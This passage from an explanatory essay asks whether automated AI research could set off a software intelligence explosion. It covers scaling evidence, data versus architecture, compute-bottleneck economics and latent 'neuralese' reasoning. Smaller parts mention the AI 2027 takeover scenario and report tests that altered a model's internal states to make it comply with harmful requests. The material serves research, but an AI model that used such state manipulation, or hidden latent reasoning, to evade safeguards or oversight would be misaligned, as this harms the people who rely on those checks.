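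The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer. Two layers did worse at every size they tested, but that is weak evidence about how a deep LSTM would perform with 100,000 times the compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, all the models processed only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers probably do better on longer texts, and the experiments don't measure any such advantage or the gains from later work that made very long texts practical to process.

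Some of the changes assumed to be scale-invariant may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs that found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. Replacing the assumed 2× gain with 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×. A commenter on the online discussion *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress (Linkpost)* pointed out that a public project to speed up GPT-2 training had gained about tenfold from mostly the same small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. That model has only 124 million parameters, so the changes might help more in larger networks.

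The experiments leave out most improvements made after the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to chain-of-thought reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. They also ran no experiments on data.

### The case for better data

Data is the main rival explanation. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the recent progress that forecasters call "algorithmic" came from training on better text and exercises. In his view, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) have practically identical architectures and training set-ups, and Qwen3 performs far better because its developers trained it on much more material resembling the tasks that people test. As evidence of spending on data, he also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training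 data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI companies.

Millidge says his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

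Newer data gave a 12× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×. Changing both at once gave about 15×, again well short of the 44× expected if the two gains multiplied. The first recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the 3.7× covers only improvements made after the switch to transformers. Byrnes reached a similar view from the literature, guessing that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

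Patel and Han's result supports Millidge, but it may not hold for the largest models. A small network has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected training data, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the model recipes. Many of the changes were meant to keep very large training runs from failing or slowing drastically, problems that small runs don't have.

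The data explanation and the transformer explanation conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a fixed body of text. Better training data might do little to reduce that loss and still greatly improve answers to exam questions. After readers took the unexplained gap as a measure of data's contribution, one of the paper's coauthors wrote in the online discussion that the paper does not claim this or address what drives capabilities in general.

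### How fast is software improving now?

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, has since revised his view. In his essay for Epoch AI he puts software progress at about 10× a year once all of training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He adds that the numbers might change with what he had for breakfast. Other estimates vary about as much:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
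|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

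The range for Gundlach and colleagues is their 485× to 35,860× spread over eleven years. The range for Ho and colleagues uses updated data, which made it much wider than in the original paper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale even when they took different tests. Its 9× applies to models at the frontier of algorithmic quality.

Most of these estimates compare models that companies chose to build, and that choice can distort the result. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company with better algorithms may need less data. If so, data will look less useful than it is, and a statistical fit will attribute too much of the progress to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data, β in the scaling law, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit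 gave about 0.04. On a first pass, that would mean they overstated the growth rate ninefold, and a tripling each year would really be growth of about 13% a year. Whitfill puts little weight on this figure, since the bias could also run the other way if companies with the best algorithms also have the most data.

Ho finds it hard to reconcile his own estimate of 10× a year with the designs of actual models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contribute, but isn't sure they account for all of the improvement. Scale-dependence can't easily explain progress in the year before he wrote, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

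Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may account for some of the past progress. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. This is a very large efficiency gain if the compute used to train the larger model is left out. But distillation doesn't help a developer build a model better than any that already exists, which an intelligence explosion would require.

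If Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff is right, software has to improve more than 2.4-fold a year for r to be above 1. Two of the five central estimates in the table are below that rate and three are above it.

### Does progress need another change like the transformer?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, because small refinements have added so little in their accounts. The transformer supplied 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, so without it only about 28% of the measured progress remains. Scaling Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.9, down to the same proportion gives about 0.5, well below the threshold for acceleration.

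That calculation is too pessimistic about software as a whole because it counts only progress in predicting text. It leaves out training on chains of thought, which produced much of the recent improvement, and most of the gains from data. It also treats the entire benefit of the transformer as a single discovery, although the design had forerunners. The period included only one such transition, which is far too few to estimate how often they happen or what progress would have looked like without one.

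The studies give fairly good evidence against the narrower idea that automated researchers could sustain an explosion just by making small adjustments to the transformer's components. Patel and Han's 3.7× gain over six years is about 24% a year, and that includes changes to training as well as architecture. Mixture-of-experts designs may be an exception. If they really gain 7× or more at large scale, this one modification of the transformer has been worth more than the combined smaller component changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

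Most of the case for progress without a new architecture therefore rests on data and post-training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han quote, notes that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by training models on different selections of text and seeing which does best. Ho likewise thinks an explosion driven by better practice environments for reinforcement learning is conceivable, though he doesn't know how far it could go. Selecting from existing text can only go so far because the internet contains a limited amount of it. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI systems can replace existing text.

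## Would a shortage of compute block a better architecture?

If the gains from data and post-training run out, automated researchers may need a better architecture to keep the feedback loop going. A fixed stock of chips could hinder them in two ways. The new design might give large gains only in training runs too large for those chips, or the researchers might lack the compute to find the design and check that it works. Both problems are called a "compute bottleneck", but evidence about one is little help in judging the other, because a design that takes little compute to find can still need a lot to produce large gains.

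### What a new design would gain on the same chips

A made-up example shows how the limit on training compute works. Its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and come from no study. Suppose an old and a new design do equally well in a small training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as compute C grows, slightly faster for the new design:

Old design: k × (C/10¹⁸)^(−0.05)

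New design: k × (C/10¹⁸)^(−0.06)

Here k is the removable loss that both designs have at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Setting the two losses equal, as for the LSTM and the transformer, gives the new design's compute-equivalent gain f, where C is the compute the old design uses:

f = (C/10¹⁸)^(1/6)

The gain is about 2.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22× at 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in 2025. A company whose last model took 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore build an equally good one with a twenty-second of the compute. It could also spend the full 10²⁶ on the new design, and the old design would then need about 40 times as much compute to catch up. (The second figure is larger because the comparison takes place further along the curve, where the gap is wider.)

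Either way, the company gets the whole gain at once, on chips it already owns. With a fixed stock of chips, a scale-dependent design would still help, but its advantage would stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute kept growing at that pace, the new design's advantage would grow by roughly 30% a year with no further research.

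A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still move compute from experiments to final training runs. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, OpenAI put 10% of its 2024 research and development compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments. It could have made the final runs ten times larger on the same chips if it had given up every experiment. In the example, that would raise the gain by only about half.

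A 40-fold gain equals about three and a half years of software progress at 3× a year, or a little over a year and a half at 10×. But it happens only once, so to keep accelerating, researchers would have to find more such designs, each in less time than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Economists usually assume that capability depends on the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T, so that better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that:

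capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. Automated researchers could then produce better and better algorithms that no one had the compute to use. This formula is an extreme case, and nobody claims that AI works exactly like this. But most of the measured gains from past progress came from two scale-dependent changes, which suggests that the usual assumption is wrong too.

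### Ways around the limit

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this limit and so overstate what research can do alone. He says many of the models also err in the other direction by assuming that software efficiency triples each year. His own guess is that it grows tenfold, which would roughly double r, the returns to software research. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though not impossible.

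Ho sees a few ways researchers could get past the limit. They might find a design that scales so well that its gain is enormous even at today's training budgets. In the example above, an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.06 would raise the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP from 22× to 1,000×. They might instead find many scale-invariant improvements, or some of each. He suspects this is hard, because otherwise people would have done it already. But he says he can't rule out that researchers would succeed, especially if they are far more capable than people.

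Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt the "we would have found them already" argument. Companies may have developed designs suited to large training runs because they expected to have them. While compute was growing several-fold a year, companies had little reason to look for the best use of a fixed amount. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that researchers look for the improvements they have most incentive to find. Automated researchers with fixed compute would have different incentives, and might find designs that keep getting more out of the same amount.

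This is plausible, but academic laboratories have had the same incentive for years because their budgets are small, and Cunningham and colleagues note that they do this kind of research to some extent. It doesn't seem to have produced a small-scale gain comparable to the transformer's advantage, since the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the transformer, together gained less than tenfold at small scale. Automated researchers would supply far more labour than any university, so the comparison is only a weak reason for pessimism.

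### How scarce experiments could cap the pace

The other problem is finding the design in the first place. AI research uses thinking to come up with ideas and compute to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI supplied far more thinking while compute stayed the same. It uses a standard formula from economics, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

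Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and Forethought sets it at one half. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

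When ρ is −1, the formula describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking becomes instantaneous, the waiting remains, so the project can go at most twice as fast. Any negative ρ puts a ceiling on the pace. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, and with α at one half the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives the pace for several values of ρ when compute stays fixed and labour multiplies.

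| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | none |

Forethought was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used an estimate of σ from American manufacturing. That estimate was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Estimates of ρ from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Progress also slows down again near the ceiling, because extra AI researchers add almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

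### Two opposite measurements

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They put the CES function into the law of motion for software, in place of a single quantity of research effort, and worked out when automated research would accelerate with compute fixed:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler models.
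- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. If that share is a third, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. So in their model, a σ below 1 would nearly rule out an explosion, whatever the value of r.

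Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that keeps its costs down will respond according to how well the two can replace each other. In the model:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

K/H is research compute per employee, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to the wage and companies use twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.6.

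Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. In the basic version of their model, σ was 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Their alternative version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by the compute used to train those models, times a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If research compute and training compute both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable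 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more of these experiments.

The same purchases can support both conclusions because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over that time, companies came to spend a larger share of their research budgets on compute. If they care about raw compute, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper, which is how companies treat substitutes. But if they care about frontier experiments, they were paying more because the price had risen and they couldn't do without them.

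The gap between the two versions survived most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu made:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar. That is generous for the last row, where the raw-compute version also falls below 1.

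A statistical reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version is that accounting for model size completely changed the answer, when it should hardly have changed it if raw compute were the right input. But the data for this version are weaker. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which puts 90% of the compute in experiments, shows how uncertain the split is. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

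### Does the ceiling apply to AI research?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling than the economic estimates imply, some of which concern the estimates themselves. They typically come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show more substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

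Forethought adds a toy example in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, without using compute. It concedes that this would never work in practice. The example also fits poorly with a fixed supply of chips, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips and would use far more compute than they saved.

A better argument is that factory data measure the effect of adding workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would also make them smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, human researchers of that quality would already reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it would be odd if extra talent stopped helping exactly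 at the level of today's best researchers.

Forethought considers any ceiling below ten implausible and doubts ceilings below thirty, because superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the choice within that range hardly matters when labour has grown tenfold, but it makes a threefold difference at 1,000× and a fortyfold difference at a million. Compute might therefore limit an explosion only in its later stages. The argument depends heavily on a judgement about the ceiling, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low one.

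The CES formula treats labour and compute alike, so if ρ were −0.4, unlimited compute with a fixed staff would also speed up research by less than six times. But AI companies have increased their compute much faster than their staff for years and still want more, which is hard to explain if labour and raw compute are such strong complements. This is some evidence for a higher ρ. It doesn't count against the frontier-experiments version, because the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way.

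Most of the disagreement is about whether better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. These are the two inputs to the CES formula, and doubling both doubles the output whatever σ is. The bottleneck then disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of the largest run, it still takes 1% after every model becomes more efficient.

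Forethought gives two reasons why a shortage of compute might not block a better architecture. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the decline applies to the world as a whole. A leading company whose own stock of chips grew fast enough could have kept its number of frontier experiments steady, and a few such companies could have produced most of the progress.

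Forethought's final argument is that AI can improve in many ways, including better data, better tools at run time and new training methods, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. This is a good point about software as a whole, but it is weaker if the other ways are exhausted and further progress requires a new architecture.

### What small tests can miss

The two designs in the worked example also show that a small experiment can mislead. In training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, they tie. At 10¹⁶, the new design's removable loss is nearly 5% higher, and it needs about twice as much compute as the old one to reach the same result. A researcher who compared them only at that size would reject the design that has a 22× advantage at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues warn of this problem and conclude that limits on compute can hinder the discovery of efficiency gains as well as their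 use.

A more careful researcher would test several sizes and find the new design about 5% behind at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2% behind at 10¹⁷ and level at 10¹⁸, so it is catching up as compute grows. Together, the three tests use about a hundred-millionth of the compute of a frontier run. But the extrapolation is hard to trust. If the new exponent is 0.055 instead of 0.06, the gain at 10²⁶ is only about 5×, and if it is 0.065, the gain is about 70×. Telling these apart takes very precise measurements, and the lines may not stay straight at larger sizes.

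Small experiments often don't show whether a method will work at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods help larger models but do nothing for small ones. Ho gives the examples of training on human feedback and training models to reason, both of which would probably have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2. People had these ideas early, or could have, but nobody could show that they worked without larger models.

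At some point a promising design needs a big test. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of a full run in the example, the new design's advantage would be 10× and hard to mistake for noise. A company with OpenAI's reported split, which uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, could run about 900 tests of that relative size if it used all its experiment compute on them. That is plenty for checking a few strong candidates, but far too few for a million AI researchers to each try an idea. Under fixed compute, progress would depend heavily on how well those researchers choose which designs to test, and there is some evidence that AI systems are getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the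 company's 2025 models.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at what earlier innovations had needed. He listed 36 improvements to the first stage of training that Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use, and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. These are some of the changes to architecture, along with the Chinchilla work on dividing compute between model size and data:

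| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Simplified normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Newer position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The transformer's developers trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A company with enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead repeat their experiments 2.5 million times. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, and researchers can confirm that the answer is unchanged without training a whole model. Barnett calculated that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if every project had been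 limited to the compute used to train GPT-2.

This is the best evidence that a shortage of compute would not prevent the discovery of a better architecture, but it leaves out much of the compute that discovery takes. Barnett counted only published experiments, so his count omits failed attempts and, in most cases, the later work that showed an innovation still helped in much larger models. These omissions probably explain why the review described by Epoch AI, which also counted validation, arrived at much higher estimates. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but its full advantage over the LSTM could only appear in training runs far larger than those in the original paper.

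The compute used to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. On that trend, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. If this growth reflects a real need, it makes an explosion on fixed chips less likely, because after ten years' worth of progress each innovation would take about 10,000 times as much compute to develop. But Barnett's figures can't show whether the discoveries needed this much compute or researchers simply used more because they had more. He found that projects with access to more hardware used more operations, and he expects that people with less would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

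### Dividing the chips

AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they design. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. They assume that the share is still small compared with staff and experiments. It cannot keep growing at that rate for long without taking compute from experiments, though more efficient software would help by reducing the compute each AI researcher needs.

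More compute doesn't always help, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that people had already worked hard on. Human improvements had cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found some gains for less, but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars on their own running costs and experiments combined. Experiments on such a small model are cheap, so the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before compute limited them. This was a single run, and newer models may do better.

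The people who disagree most about these bottlenecks give surprisingly similar forecasts. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15% for software progress of the same size. Both forecasts are for an extreme outcome, and progress could speed up for a while, and even sustain itself, without coming near it.

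To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. It also proposes testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though a full answer would take a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

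## What would change if models reasoned in continuous vectors instead of text?

In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results in its internal vectors, often called "neuralese", instead of writing them out as text. It is a useful test case for the debate about new designs because the basic idea is already public and researchers have measured some of its gains and drawbacks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI overtaking people, includes latent reasoning as one of two breakthroughs that let automated researchers build a much stronger model.

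### What a token leaves out

Hard problems take many steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single run through a model's layers can perform only a limited number of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in current frontier models at around 100. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes an intermediate result into its chain of thought, and the next run continues from that result.

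Writing a result as text discards most of the model's internal state. After the last layer, that state is a vector of several thousand numbers, but the program keeps only one token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. *AI 2027* gives a more cautious figure of over 1,000 times.

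These ratios overstate the loss. Besides the token, the model stores vectors from every layer for every earlier position, and attention lets later runs read them. If a model works out a sum and writes "17", the next run can use both the token and much of the calculation that produced it. A vector's size in bits is also only an upper limit on the useful information in it.

A later run can use an earlier result only in layers above the one that produced it. Suppose a 100-layer model produces an intermediate result at layer 80. The next run can use that result only from layer 81 onwards, so it has 20 layers in which to build on it. If it reaches a further result at layer 95, the run after that has five layers left. A result can return to the first layer only as a token. The bottleneck therefore limits serial depth, the number of computing steps a model can perform in sequence before it must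 write a token.

A few tokens can convey a number or a name, and a chain of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 16,600 bits. Replacing tokens with vectors would help most where an intermediate result is hard to put into words, or where writing it out takes many tokens that add nothing to the reasoning.

### Feeding the state back in

The best-known attempt to remove the bottleneck is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta. An ordinary model turns its final state h into probabilities, picks a token x, and looks up the stored vector e(x) for that token. Coconut skips these steps while it reasons:

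Ordinary model: next input = e(x), where x is the chosen token

Coconut: next input = h

The model reasons in this way for a fixed number of steps and then goes back to writing text for its answer.

Training starts from ordinary written solutions. In the first stage, one or two vectors replace the first written step. In the next stage, vectors replace the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. Each stage trains the model only to predict the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to encode the step it replaced as long as it helps with that prediction.

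Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with school maths problems (GSM8K), simple logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and logic puzzles with many false trails (ProsQA). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same training stages, blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
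| Same training stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Coconut's lead of nearly 20 points on ProsQA is weak evidence for latent reasoning, because 18 of those points remain without the vectors. Almost all the gain came from gradually removing the written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that a lack of computing steps may not have limited the models on these puzzles.

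The maths problems are better evidence that the vectors help, because Coconut scored 10 points more on them than the version with pause tokens. It still scored almost 9 points less than written reasoning, but it used about 8 tokens and vectors combined per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. GPT-2 could learn to reason in vectors only with written reasoning to guide it. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual stages and trained the model to use vectors from the start, its maths score fell to 14.4%, lower than with no reasoning at all.

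### Several branches in one vector

A vector could in principle hold several lines of reasoning at once, while a written chain of thought follows one at a time. To look for this, Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut partway through ProsQA puzzles and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, the model gave its top option a probability of 0.33 after one latent step. After two steps it gave 0.87 to an option on a different branch, so writing down its first choice would have put it on the wrong path.

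This resembles breadth-first search, in which a program explores all the branches one step at a time instead of following one to its end. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a small transformer can do this with vectors. Their problem is a network of n points joined by one-way links, and the task is to decide which of two points a path from the start can reach. Each point v has its own vector u(v), at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the model's latent vector is

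t(c) = [sum of u(v) over every point v within c links of the start] / √(number of those points)

Because the vectors are at right angles, the dot product of t(c) and any u(v) shows whether point v is in the sum. At each step, attention finds all the links that start from points in the sum, and the model adds the points at their other ends. The search therefore moves outwards along every path at once. It takes D steps, where D is the greatest distance between two connected points in the network. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that writes its steps as tokens takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of points. For a network of 100 points where D is 10, the search takes 10 steps instead of something like 10,000.

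Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps, so the true gap could be much smaller. In experiments, though, a two-layer model with latent steps beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning. The smaller model also learned to hold several branches at once, even though its training examples showed only one correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses the training process to explain why.

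It is unclear how far this carries over to harder problems. The proof needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but large language models have around 100,000 tokens and only thousands of dimensions. They would have to use vectors that are only roughly at right angles to each other, and errors would build up as more branches shared the space. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the model has to store only which points it has reached, whereas a branch of a mathematical proof or a research plan contains far more information. A text model can also explore branches in parallel if a developer runs several copies, although this takes more compute.

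### Do the latent steps do any reasoning?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, once with written steps and once with five latent vectors. Then they gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the reasoning for each question with reasoning from another question. If a model relies on its reasoning, its accuracy should drop sharply after the swap.

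With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43%, and more than half of the answers changed. With latent reasoning, accuracy never fell by more than about 3 points, and 8–23% of the answers changed. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered the models' internal states to try to make them comply with harmful requests. Altering the written steps worked about half the time in two of the models, while altering the latent steps worked less than 10% of the time in all four. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Coconut's vectors are mostly placeholders and that the rest of the model computes the answers.

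That seems right for these tasks. But many exam questions test knowledge and need little step-by-step reasoning, so the vectors may not have been needed. Written reasoning also often states an answer, and a model given the wrong text may copy that answer. The swap test also did not use GSM8K, the one set of problems where Coconut's vectors clearly raised the score. The two studies' results are consistent if the vectors help somewhat with multi-step arithmetic like GSM8K's and very little elsewhere.

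Zhang and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts. They trained a Coconut model on questions where option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced questions. This is weaker evidence because they did not use the same biased questions to train a model that writes out its reasoning, which might have learned the same shortcut.

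### Catching up with written reasoning

For a while, latent reasoning looked worse as models got larger. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared several methods on GSM8K. One of them, CODI, trains a model to match its internal state to that of a "teacher" that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). SIM-CoT adds a helper network that must recover each written step from the corresponding vector. Fan and colleagues' own method is LOTUS.

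| Model | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

LOTUS inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of the solution. The model processes all 150 together, adds the resulting vectors to its input, and repeats this six times, which makes it a kind of looped model. During training, each position has to predict the matching token of a written solution. After training, the model writes only the answer.

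In a 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds with continuous vectors and 339 with written reasoning, a 2.5× speed-up. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, the speed-up was 6.9×, with almost the same accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also trained a version only on final answers, without making the latent positions match the written steps. It scored 63.3%, compared with 38.3% for a model that answers directly. Coconut had gained nothing from similar training, so a better design seems to have made it easier to learn latent reasoning without a written guide. The version trained only on answers still scored about 8 points lower than written reasoning.

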